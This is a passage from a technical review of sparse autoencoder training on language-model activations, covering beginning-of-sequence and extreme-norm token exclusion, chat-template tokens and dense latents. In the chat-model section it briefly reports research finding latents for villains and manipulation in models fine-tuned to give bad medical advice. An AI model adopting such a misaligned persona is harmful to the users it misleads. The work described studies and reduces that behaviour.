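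However, the SAE with LayerNorm captured fewer biological concepts than the one without preprocessing, even though far more of its latents were alive. On synthetic data with γ = 40, LayerNorm didn't solve the problem of dead latents, and it made the latents match the true directions less closely. Simon and colleagues don't explain the loss of quality. One possible reason is that many latents still use part of their capacity to represent the offset, because LayerNorm shortens the offset but doesn't make it smaller relative to the variation between tokens.

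Simon and colleagues scale each token to a norm of √d and credit this method to Templeton and colleagues, who instead describe one scalar for the whole dataset. The results therefore don't test Anthropic's recipe, but they do show that a low share of dead latents is not enough to judge a preprocessing method. On the same ESM3 layer, centering improved both the share of dead latents and the concept count, so rescaling is not a substitute for centering when γ is high.

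## Leaving out beginning-of-sequence and extreme-norm tokens

Per-token normalization keeps the extreme tokens in the training data but gives them less weight. A simpler remedy is to leave them out. The language model still processes the whole text, but the SAE never receives the activations of these tokens.

### Two rules for choosing the tokens

One rule excludes tokens by type or position. Lieberum and colleagues run Gemma 2 on a sequence and train on the activations from all tokens except BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. Excluding BOS loses no information about the text, because BOS comes first and can attend only to itself, so its activation at a given layer is the same in every text.

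The other rule is to discard every activation whose norm exceeds a chosen cutoff. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team describes using such a filter to stabilize training, but does not state the cutoff. They found extreme norms most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a sequence. They credit the practice to dictionary_learning, an open-source training library by Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller.

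Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, ordinary and extreme norms are so far apart that all three cutoffs gave the same results, removing about 0.8% of tokens. The first position makes up 0.78% of tokens in 128-token contexts, so most of the removed tokens were probably first tokens. At layer 30, as noted earlier, the choice of cutoff does matter, so a norm rule needs checking at every layer.

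### How much each exclusion lowers PC1's share

Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 on different subsets of the same tokens, using 128 texts, each cut to at most 128 tokens. The table gives PC1's share of the variance, w1.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
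| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, one position accounts for nearly all of PC1's dominance, and dropping that position solves the problem. In the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, dropping it changes w1 very little.

The small changes in w1 are somewhat misleading, because w1 is a poor measure of how much extreme variance an exclusion removes. A better measure is w1/(1 − w1), the ratio of variance along PC1 to variance in all other directions combined. In Pythia-1.4B, dropping the first position lowers this ratio from 22 to 11, removing about half of PC1's excess variance. In Qwen, the ratio falls by 60%, from about 770 to 310, but PC1 still has about 310 times as much variance as the rest combined. An exclusion rule has to catch nearly all of the extreme tokens before w1 falls noticeably.

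About 1.9% of tokens in Delisle and Tan's Qwen evaluation had very large norms, but the first position makes up only 1.3% of the tokens in this sample, so the rest of Qwen's extreme tokens must be at later positions. A rule based on token identity would not help either, because the tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen-2.5 add no BOS token by default, and the first position therefore holds an ordinary piece of text. The norm rule is the remaining option for Qwen and Pythia.

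Gemma-2-2B seems to need all special tokens removed, probably because of padding. Short texts in a batch are padded to a common length. If the padding comes before the text, a short text's first position holds a padding token and its BOS token comes later. Dropping the first position then removes the BOS token only from texts that fill the whole context.

The measurements fit this explanation closely. At a context length of 512, which none of the texts filled, dropping the first slot left w1 unchanged at 70.79%. At a length of 128, the token counts imply that about 50 of the 128 texts filled the context. Removing 50 of 128 identical BOS vectors should lower w1 from 76.5% to about 66.5%, and the measured value is 66.7%. Code that drops tokens by their index in the array can therefore miss the BOS token without raising an error, so it is safer to check each token's identity.

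### Removing BOS from the text is different

Researchers can leave the BOS token out of the SAE's training data while keeping it in the text the model reads. Delisle and Tan also ran two models without adding a BOS token to the text.

| Model | BOS in the text? | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 98.2% | 91.3% |
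| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In Gemma-2-2B, the dominant direction disappears without the BOS token. An ordinary word in the first position apparently doesn't produce a comparable activation, so the BOS token itself seems to be the cause.

Llama-3.1-8B behaves differently. When the input starts with a BOS token, almost all of the model's massive activations are at that token. If the BOS token is left out, PC1 holds even more of the variance, and dropping the first position no longer helps. The ratio w1/(1 − w1) falls from about 56 to 10, so roughly a fifth of the variance along PC1 comes from later tokens. Delisle and Tan do not identify these later tokens, which may include full stops or line breaks, as in LLaMA2-7B.

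Anyone who disables the BOS token in Llama and then drops the first position therefore loses an ordinary word from every text and keeps enough extreme tokens to dominate the variance. Disabling the BOS token can also cause errors after training. If an SAE's training texts all began with a BOS token and the experimenter left out that token's activations, the SAE had no massive activations to learn from. When the model later runs on text without a BOS token, massive activations appear on ordinary words, and the SAE is likely to reconstruct them badly.

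### Training on norm-filtered data

To measure how much filtering out extreme tokens harms SAEs, Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs after removing every training activation whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median distance. They compared these with their standard SAEs on tokens below the cutoff and on all tokens, averaging the results over three seeds.

| Model | Training data | Content FVU below cutoff | Total FVU, all tokens | Loss with SAE |
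|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All tokens | 0.136 | 0.0043 | 4.114 |
| GPT-2 | Filtered | 0.134 | 3.53 | 5.320 |
| Pythia-1.4B | All tokens | 0.229 | 0.0091 | 3.196 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Filtered | 0.228 | 0.080 | 3.504 |
| Gemma-2-2B | All tokens | 0.198 | 0.044 | 3.042 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Filtered | 0.195 | 6.44 | 3.769 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | All tokens | 0.278 | 0.0004 | 2.505 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Filtered | 0.343 | 0.315 | 2.866 |

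On ordinary tokens, filtering improves content FVU by at most 1.5% in the first three models, so the extreme tokens did little to worsen the reconstruction of the others. In Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering makes content FVU 23% worse, and Delisle and Tan do not explain why. These results give little reason to filter for accuracy. They don't test whether filtering improves stability, which was the Qwen Team's reason for it, because the standard SAEs trained without trouble on these models.

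The filtered SAEs reconstruct the excluded tokens poorly. The GPT-2 SAE has a total FVU of 3.53 on these tokens, far worse than a constant guess. Missing the massive activation accounts for only part of this error. About 70% of the error lies outside PC1, where the SAE adds large components that are not in the original activation.

This is because a latent's score in a TopK encoder is a dot product, which grows with the norm of the input. In the earlier example with norms of 100 and 3,000, a latent whose encoder row has a cosine of only 0.1 with the extreme token gets a score of 300, three times the norm of an ordinary token. Training on ordinary tokens does not penalize that small overlap. TopK then picks the 64 largest of these accidental scores and passes them to the decoder at full size.

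The damage spreads to other tokens because many attention heads use the extreme tokens as attention sinks. The filtered SAE raises GPT-2's loss by 1.2 nats compared with the standard SAE, which multiplies perplexity by 3.3. The increase is 0.73 nats for Gemma-2-2B, 0.36 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.31 for Pythia-1.4B. Total FVU predicts this increase poorly. It is 20 times as high for the filtered Gemma SAE as for the filtered Qwen SAE, but the increase in loss is only twice as large.

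### Filter first, then compute the mean

The order of filtering and centering also matters. For both the standard and the filtered SAE, total FVU on GPT-2 tokens below the cutoff is about 0.69 times content FVU. By the earlier formula, about 31% of these tokens' squared distance from the mean must lie along the original PC1. But once the first position is removed, no direction in GPT-2 accounts for more than 3.9% of the variance.

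This is probably because the scores still use the mean of all training tokens, including the extreme ones. As in the five-token example, this leaves every ordinary token with the same offset along PC1, which enlarges the denominator of total FVU without adding any differences between tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the offset seems to supply about 95% of the denominator. This is why the standard SAE's total FVU on ordinary tokens is only 0.014 while its content FVU is 0.278.

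Computing the center after filtering avoids this and the dead latents that a badly placed mean can cause. If the cutoff depends on distances from a center, the geometric median is again safer than the mean.

### Using the SAE inside the model

Someone who puts a filtered SAE's reconstructions back into the model can either leave the excluded tokens' activations unchanged or replace them too and accept the damage. To leave them unchanged, the code runs the model up to the SAE's layer, applies the same rule as in training, by token identity or by norm, and replaces only the activations that pass. The rest of the model then runs on a mixture of reconstructions and original activations.

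This keeps the attention sinks intact, so the loss should be close to that of a standard SAE, at least in the three models where filtering did not worsen results on ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan measured loss with all tokens replaced, so their results don't show whether this is true.

Leaving out tokens works only if the SAE's user knows the rule for excluding them. If the rule is based on token identity, a list of token types is enough. If it is based on norm, the user needs the cutoff for each layer in the model's own units. *Qwen-Scope* does not publish its cutoff, which makes its SAEs harder to use correctly. A guess that is too high gives the SAE extreme tokens it can't handle, while one that is too low leaves ordinary tokens unexplained.

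The exclusion rule also affects what a reported loss means. Lieberum and colleagues mask special tokens when they average their metrics, including the increase in loss. Masking a token's loss does not by itself keep the token's original activation in place, so a badly reconstructed BOS token can still raise the loss on every later token.

How much interpretability suffers depends on which tokens are left out. The BOS vector is constant, so an SAE that leaves it out misses nothing that varies between texts. A norm rule can also remove tokens in the middle of a text, such as the "and" and "of" tokens that carry massive activations in Mixtral-8x7B. No latent then describes those tokens, so anyone tracing information through them has only the raw activations to work with. In vision models, registers can avoid this loss because they move the extreme values out of the image patches.

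### Chat models

Chat models are trained on conversations formatted with a template, which uses marker tokens to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Tokenizers usually list these markers as special tokens, so code that drops all special tokens removes them along with BOS. Lieberum and colleagues' rule excludes only start, end and padding tokens, so it keeps the turn markers.

There is good reason to keep template tokens in an SAE's training data. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a search for latents that change when a model learns to give bad medical advice. The search uses activations from the last template token before the model's answer, because that token holds rich information about the coming response. The latents that changed most included ones for villains, sarcasm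 and psychological manipulation. Removing ten such latents in each model noticeably reduced its rate of misaligned answers. An SAE trained without template tokens would have had no examples of activations from that position.

*Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on reconstructing template tokens. The usual way to collect activations is to join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length, here 2,048 tokens, so a block can begin partway through one conversation and end partway through another. The paper's method, FAST, instead runs the model on each conversation separately, with its template. The paper compares FAST with using blocks of ordinary web and book text and with using blocks of the same chat data, with 40.96 million training tokens each time.

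For a ReLU SAE on layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the FAST paper reports errors on special tokens of 0.6468 for FAST, 1.5093 for chat data in blocks and 5.1985 for ordinary text in blocks. The abstract calls these mean squared errors, but according to a footnote they are base-2 logarithms of those errors. The table converts these figures, and those for a JumpReLU SAE, back to mean squared errors.

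| Training data | Error on special tokens, ReLU | Error on special tokens, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in blocks | 36.7 | 0.062 |
| Chat data in blocks | 2.8 | 0.0037 |
| FAST | 1.6 | 0.0012 |

Most of the improvement comes from using chat data at all. In the ReLU SAE, this cuts the error by a factor of 13, which is unsurprising because ordinary text contains no turn markers. Processing each conversation separately cuts it by a further factor of 1.8, or 3.2 in the JumpReLU SAE. This second benefit is concentrated on special tokens. Over all tokens in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, FAST's error was only about 2% lower than the error from training on chat data in blocks.

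*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, attributes the gain to attention. In a block, tokens can attend to an unrelated earlier conversation, which adds noise to the SAE's gradients. The paper's proof that this lowers the signal-to-noise ratio assumes that the noise averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the clean gradient, and the conclusion follows almost directly from those assumptions. The measured ratios are more informative than the proof, at 0.50 for FAST and 0.26 for blocks.

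Massive activations could explain some of the same gain. Every conversation in Qwen2.5's chat format begins with the marker that opens a turn, so in FAST the first position, where massive activations are most common, always holds this marker. In blocks, the first position usually holds an ordinary token from the middle of a conversation, and nearly all markers come later.

A rough calculation shows that this one token per conversation could account for the whole difference in the ReLU column, if the errors are in the model's original units. Suppose a conversation has ten special tokens and only the first is extreme, about 15,000 from the mean, the distance estimated earlier for the base model. If the SAE reconstructs the other nine perfectly, an error of just under 8% of that distance on the first token gives an average error of 36.7 per coordinate, and an error of 1.6% gives FAST's figure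 of 1.6.

Massive activations may not explain FAST's advantage over training on chat data in blocks. They look much the same whatever the token, and block training also supplies thousands of similar vectors, since 40.96 million tokens make 20,000 blocks. Scoring the first marker separately from the later ones would help settle the question. If FAST's advantage disappeared without the first marker, massive activations would be the better explanation.

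FAST also seems to improve the latents themselves, and this improvement is harder to attribute to massive activations. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 128 random latents from each SAE by how clear a pattern their top examples showed. For one Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct SAE, 27 latents received one of the two highest scores with FAST, compared with 13 when training on chat data in blocks and 9 when training on ordinary text. FAST scored highest for every SAE they evaluated.

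For chat models, it is sensible to leave out the opening token if the template always starts with the same marker, because its activation vector is then the same in every conversation. The activations at later markers depend on the conversation, so those tokens should stay unless their norms are extreme.

### Early positions beyond the first

Activations remain unevenly distributed after the first token is dropped. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) point out in *Tokenized SAEs* that short contexts are heavily over-represented in the training data. Each token's activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so every text has the same activation at BOS, and the next position has only as many possible activations as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

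One set of SAEs for GPT-2 was trained on about 300 million tokens with contexts of 256, so the training data included about 1.2 million copies of the BOS vector. If 5% of texts began with the same word, there would also be almost 60,000 copies of that word's activation after BOS. Deep in a text, the exact context almost never repeats. An SAE can therefore lower its average error by memorizing the common short contexts, even though their activations are among the least interesting in the data.

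Dooms and Wilhelm found signs of this in RES-JB, a published set of GPT-2 SAEs. At layer 8, 76% of latents fired on some single token placed after BOS. They estimate that 35–45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Reconstruction error was also lower for common tokens than for rare ones. This may be another reason, besides the simplicity of early activations, why Lieberum and colleagues measured low errors at the start of sequences.

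Leaving out the first few positions, or using longer contexts, would reduce the number of exact repeats with little loss of data. Dropping eight positions from a context of 256 removes 3% of the data. But this probably wouldn't solve the larger problem, because common words occur often at every position, and an activation deep in a text still resembles the activation for its latest token alone. Across the models and layers tested, more than 20% of activations were closer to the vector for their own token than to that of any other token in the vocabulary.

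Their remedy is to give the SAE this predictable part directly. They add a table T with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary, so the reconstruction for token t becomes

x̂ = Dz + b + T(t)

The encoder does not change. Each table entry T(t) starts as a multiple of the activation at token t when t directly follows BOS. Without BOS, the token would be in first position, where a massive activation could obscure the token-specific information. Each entry is updated only when its token appears, so the table needs a higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE, up to 100 times as high.

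At the same reconstruction error, GPT-2 SAEs with the table used about 25% fewer active latents. They also reached the final scores of ordinary TopK SAEs 6 to 10 times faster. In Pythia-1.4B, replacing layer 12 with the reconstruction raised the loss by 4.5% with the table and 7.6% without it, though both SAEs had little training. The latents also seem more interesting. In a blind rating of 20 latents per SAE, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, the average for TopK rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the table, but Dooms and Wilhelm warn that this sample is too small for firm conclusions.

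The table T has its own entry for BOS, so it can store the constant BOS vector, including its massive activation, without using any latents. Some of the improvement in reconstruction could come from that one entry, a possibility their paper does not examine. The table would help less in models such as Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations occur on ordinary words, because the same word can have an extreme activation in first position and a normal one everywhere else.

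## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Ideally, each latent in an SAE would fire on few tokens, but many SAEs also learn dense latents, which by a common convention fire on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) gives their usual range as 10% to 50%. Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are training artifacts, uninterpretable background or signals that the model uses on most tokens, but the geometry of the activations explains why they appear.

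### Why constant variation produces dense latents

Suppose the training loss adds λ each time a latent fires. Reconstructing an activation's component a along some direction lowers the squared error by a², so firing lowers the loss only if |a| is greater than √λ. A TopK SAE has no λ, but the weakest of the k selected latents sets a similar cutoff.

If a direction's values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 3√λ, about 74% of tokens exceed the cutoff, so the latents for this direction have to fire on most tokens. A direction that is zero on 99% of tokens and 30√λ on the rest has almost the same variance, but its latent fires on only 1% of tokens. Density therefore depends on how many tokens share the variance as well as on the variance itself.

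Latents that represent massive activations can fire on few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the BOS token accounts for nearly all of the dominance of the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan found that the 62 latents that together reconstruct PC1 fire almost exclusively on that token. BOS appears only once per text, so a search for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens would miss them.

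A badly placed center can make a latent fire on a large share of tokens. In the five-token example, subtracting the mean gave the ordinary tokens an offset of −20. Until the decoder bias learns that offset, some latent has to supply it on every ordinary token.

Interference can also raise the firing rate. Gao and colleagues always found a first-position latent among the densest latents in various SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2. It fires on about 30% of tokens, but its activations after the first position are mostly much smaller. They suspect that these small activations come from accidental overlap with the first-position direction. Their normalization may contribute, because it makes the first token's activation vector no longer than the others.

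### Two latents for one line

Latents in ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs are normally non-negative. A latent with decoder direction v can therefore add v to the reconstruction but cannot subtract it. If a direction's values are symmetric around zero, one such latent reconstructs only half of its variance. A second latent with decoder direction −v can reconstruct the other half. Write a₊ for a when a is positive and zero otherwise, and a₋ for −a when a is negative and zero otherwise. Then

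a₊v + a₋(−v) = av

In the example with a standard deviation of 3√λ, each of the two latents fires on about 37% of tokens.

If a lies between −M and M, a single latent can reconstruct every value with a decoder bias of −Mv and an activation of a + M. But this latent fires on practically every token, while at most one latent of the pair needs to fire on any token, and neither needs to when a is close to zero. If a is spread evenly over the range, the single latent also incurs a larger L1 penalty, because its average activation is M, compared with M/2 for the pair. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) solves a simple case exactly and finds that the optimal non-negative code for a single number has one unit for its positive part and one for its negative part.

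Some SAEs allow negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes an SAE that selects latents by absolute value, so a single latent can represent both ends of an axis such as positive and negative sentiment. This saves a latent but doesn't make the code sparser, because merging two latents that each fire on 37% of tokens gives one that fires on 74%. Opposite directions also don't necessarily form one meaningful axis. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives latents separate positive and negative sides, and one of its latents responds to the ends of expository sentences on its positive side and to the middle of dialogue turns on its negative side. The paper reports that the benefit of this approach depends on where in the model the SAE reads.

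### Measuring opposite pairs

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measure how close a latent is to having an exact opposite with an antipodality score. For latent i, with encoder row e_i and decoder direction d_i, the score is

s_i = the maximum, over all other latents j, of cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)

If both cosines are close to −1, their product is close to 1. Suppose the first latent's encoder and decoder vectors are both (1, 0), and the second latent's are both (−0.96, 0.28). Both cosines are −0.96, so both latents score 0.92. Two unrelated latents with cosines of 0.1 would score 0.01.

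With zero biases, the input (5, 0) gives pre-activations of 5 and −4.8, so only the first latent fires and the reconstruction is exact. The input (−5, 0) gives −5 and 4.8, so only the second latent fires and the reconstruction is about (−4.61, 1.34). The squared error is 1.96, about 8% of the input's squared norm of 25. A score of 0.92 can therefore leave a noticeable error on one half of the line.

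Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, since the product of two cosines near 1 is itself near 1. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that scores approach 1 only when both cosines are close to −1. The score rises strongly with density, and most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The same pattern appears in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token, as the formula for covering a line predicts.

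### Removing the dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents are accidents of training, in which case changing the activations should not prevent them. They trained a TopK SAE on activations from a billion tokens at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, the model's last layer, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained a third SAE after instead removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

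Almost no dense latents appeared after the dense subspace was removed, but they were still common in the control. Longer training didn't eliminate dense latents, and their number stabilized within about 100,000 steps.

This is strong evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, but weaker evidence that the latents are meaningful. The control matches the number of latents removed but not the variance, and dense latents probably cover directions with more variance on ordinary tokens. The calculation with λ implies that any direction that varies enough on most tokens should produce dense latents, even if the variation is noise. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the model uses these directions.

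### Six classes of dense latents

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied what dense latents represent in Gemma-2-2B, using the Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at each layer. They sorted the dense latents into six classes, using an automated test for each class.

| Class | Test | Apparent signal |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation beyond ±0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Place in a sentence, paragraph or context |
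| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the expected direction | The topic currently active in a text |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder row's length lies in the 10 directions that affect word scores least | In some cases, the model's uncertainty |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses start with the same character | First letter of the next token |
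| Meaningful-word | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs |
| PCA | Cosine above 0.75 with PC1 | The direction of greatest variance |

**Position.** The test for position latents uses each token's projection onto the latent's decoder direction, measured on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. Position signals are naturally dense because every token has a position, and predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the token is. One latent for paragraph position did not respond when the researchers added extra line breaks for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph boundaries.

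Context-binding latents fire on long stretches of text, but their apparent meaning changes from text to text. A pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether the model uses such pairs, the researchers pushed the activation toward one member or the other while Gemma wrote a continuation. A second language model then judged which member's earlier examples the continuation resembled. For the layer 12 pair, 4% of judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 71% when they came from other texts.

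This fits the idea that the direction temporarily represents whatever topic is active. But examples from an unrelated text would often match a specific continuation poorly anyway, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues say they can't rule out that the direction has a general meaning that is hard to describe. This class is probably the least certain of the six.

The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Some directions, called the matrix's approximate nullspace, barely affect these scores but contribute much of the residual vector's length. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents pass the nullspace test. Three quarters of those are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

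Removing one pair of these latents made the model more certain, lowering the entropy of its predictions. The effect was much smaller when the researchers fixed the scaling factor in the normalization. Extra length in these directions probably makes the normalization shrink everything else, which evens out the scores. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest that some of them may instead carry the signal for attention sinks.

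**Alphabet.** In layer 25, 114 latents pass this test, of which 21 are dense. One promotes tokens that begin with R and fires on 16% of tokens. Others cover longer prefixes, such as "br", and fire on fewer than 1%. The 21 dense ones are about 20% of the layer's dense latents, so the layer has roughly 105 dense latents in total, or 0.6% of the SAE.

**Meaningful-word latents.** The researchers recorded which latents fired on about 200,000 tokens labelled by part of speech. They measured how well a word's category predicted whether a latent fired using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single categories such as verbs predicted firing poorly, but grouping all content words together gave an AUC of around 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers.

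One pair of opposite dense latents consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component (PC1). Most other dense latents have little of their length in the top five principal components, so dense latents don't simply reproduce PCA. Changing the SAE's size or L0 didn't remove the latents aligned with PC1 or add many more.

### Which classes reflect outlier directions

Only the PCA latents are defined by the direction of greatest variance. Lieberum and colleagues excluded BOS when they trained Gemma Scope, though, so its massive activation probably didn't produce these two latents. The pair must capture variation among ordinary tokens, where PC1 is far less dominant.

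Nullspace latents are less directly connected to outlier directions. Their subspace contains a large share of the residual stream's norm, and attention sinks may also link the two. Some dense latents may also be related to the mean offset. In an analysis of all layers, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found a group of very dense latents whose decoder directions align with the decoder bias or its negative. If the bias has learned the mean offset, these latents can adjust how much of that offset each token receives.

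Position, context-binding, alphabet and meaningful-word latents have other roles. The tests for them depend on the text or the model's output, not on variance, so removing massive activations probably would not eliminate them.

### Changes across layers

The classes of dense latents vary by layer, following the order of the model's processing. Latents for sentence and paragraph position are common before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole context appear throughout. In layers 0 to 4, meaningful-word latents briefly raise the number of dense latents, mostly just above the 5% and 10% cutoffs. Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers. The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers, where the nullspace and alphabet latents appear.

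The subspace that dense latents span changes in the same way. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured the angles between these subspaces in different layers, where 0° means complete overlap and 90° means none. Layers 0 to 4 share one subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both. Subspaces of randomly chosen sparse latents were close to 90° apart in every pair of layers, so not every set of latents shows this overlap.

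### Artifact, background or signal

Gao and colleagues favoured the artifact explanation for opposite pairs. Their densest GPT-2 latents included two that follow position in the context and one for repetitive text, such as lists of dates. The first-position and repetition latents always seemed to have an opposite, and the less dense latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. They conjectured that the pairs came from a failure of optimization, with the less dense latent cancelling unwanted activations of the denser one.

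Cancellation requires both latents to fire on the same token. If the members of a pair never fire together, as *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports, the conjecture can't explain most pairs. A simpler explanation is that the two latents cover opposite directions along one line. This also suggests why one member may look uninterpretable, since the opposite of "repetitive text" may just be ordinary text.

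Chen and Batson (2025), in *Interpretable dense features*, found plausible interpretations for 6 of the 10 densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. A cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict the outputs of MLP blocks across several layers instead of reconstructing its input. The interpretations mostly involved grammar or tokenization, such as content words, line breaks and commas. Chen and Batson write that Anthropic's interpretability team had often assumed dense latents were noise or background. The finding surprised them because, with so many latents available, they expected training to split dense latents into sparser ones. The sample is small and the interpretations are the researchers' own, but the result is evidence against treating all dense latents as noise.

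No opposite pairs were found among the transcoder's latents. The latents for content words, line breaks and commas had similarities of about 0.5. The two most complementary in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for possible endings, had a similarity of only −0.14. This doesn't contradict the results for SAEs, because an SAE needs two latents to reconstruct both signs of a direction, while a transcoder represents transformations, which need not have opposites.

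The remaining uninterpretable latents may be mixtures of real signals. Suppose two perpendicular features each appear on 5% of tokens, independently of each other. Two latents aligned with them fire a total of 0.1 times per token on average. If the latents instead point halfway between the features, both must fire whenever either feature appears, which almost doubles the total. Sparsity therefore favours the aligned latents. But if both features are active on every token, either pair of latents fires twice per token, so the sparsity limit does not favour the true directions.

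This would explain why *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that the dense subspace stays the same across training seeds while the individual latents change. It also makes the label for a single latent less reliable. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, latents that follow full stops also tend to follow line breaks. Chen and Batson suggest that their uninterpretable latents could be parts of a more interpretable subspace.

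The evidence suggests that dense directions are real, but not that every dense latent has a clear meaning. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they studied, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy combinations of sparse features.

### When a large k makes latents dense

The explanation that dense latents are artifacts is more plausible for SAEs with too many active latents. In a TopK SAE with n latents, k of which are active on each token, the average latent fires on a fraction k/n of tokens. This fraction is about 0.1% when k is 32 and n is 32,768, but 25% when k is 512 and n is 2,048, so in the second case the average latent is dense regardless of what the activations contain.

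Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE can also learn the k directions with the most variance, as PCA does. This solution becomes competitive as k approaches the number of coordinates, which is 768 in GPT-2. For k = 512, it would need 1,024 latents to cover both signs, each firing on about half of all tokens. They looked for such solutions by measuring the average density of the 768 densest latents in each SAE. Dense solutions began to appear around k = 256 and were clearest at k = 512.

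At k = 512, adding more latents reduced the error much less, and the latents were noticeably less interpretable. Removing a single latent also no longer had a sparse effect on the model's predictions. One automated measure of interpretability did not detect the problem because it checked whether simple token patterns could predict when a latent fires, which is easy for a latent that fires almost everywhere.

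The experimenter's choice of k makes these latents dense. The Gemma Scope SAEs typically use about 40 to 130 active latents for activations with at least 2,304 coordinates, so the same explanation probably doesn't apply to their dense latents.

### Penalties on firing frequency

An L0 penalty does little to prevent dense latents. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025), in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, explain that average L0 is just the sum of all latents' firing frequencies. One latent that fires on 50% of tokens therefore costs as much as fifty that each fire on 1%. Their remedy adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

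penalty = λ × the sum, over all latents, of f_i(1 + f_i/f₀)

Here f_i is the latent's firing frequency, and f₀ is the frequency at which the added term equals the ordinary L0 term. If f₀ is 10%, the fifty sparse latents together receive a penalty of 0.55λ and the dense one receives 3λ. Under plain L0, the sparse group and the dense latent would each receive 0.5λ. Penalizing only the square of the frequency would be simpler, but it would penalize rare latents too little and push all frequencies toward the average.

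The Google DeepMind researchers trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The new penalty removed most dense latents and left the firing frequencies of the others largely unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with a standard JumpReLU SAE at the same L0, but compared well with TopK.

The penalty's effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the scores. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations on new text. The scores showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally, but the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU when latents were weighted by how often they fired. Weighting by frequency suits someone who reads the active latents on a typical token, since the same few dense latents will appear repeatedly. However, the scores also rose with L0 beyond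 a certain point, which the researchers could not explain. They were unsure whether the penalty was an overall improvement.

A reader objected in a comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* that dense latents could be directions in a subspace that really is dense. Splitting them might then raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. This could happen because splitting lowers the sparsity penalty. When f₀ is 10%, two opposite latents that each fire on 37% of tokens have a total penalty of about 3.5λ. If ten latents divide the same tokens evenly, each fires on 7.4%, and the total penalty falls to 1.3λ. L0 and the reconstruction can stay the same, but five latents, instead of one, now represent each half of a single line.

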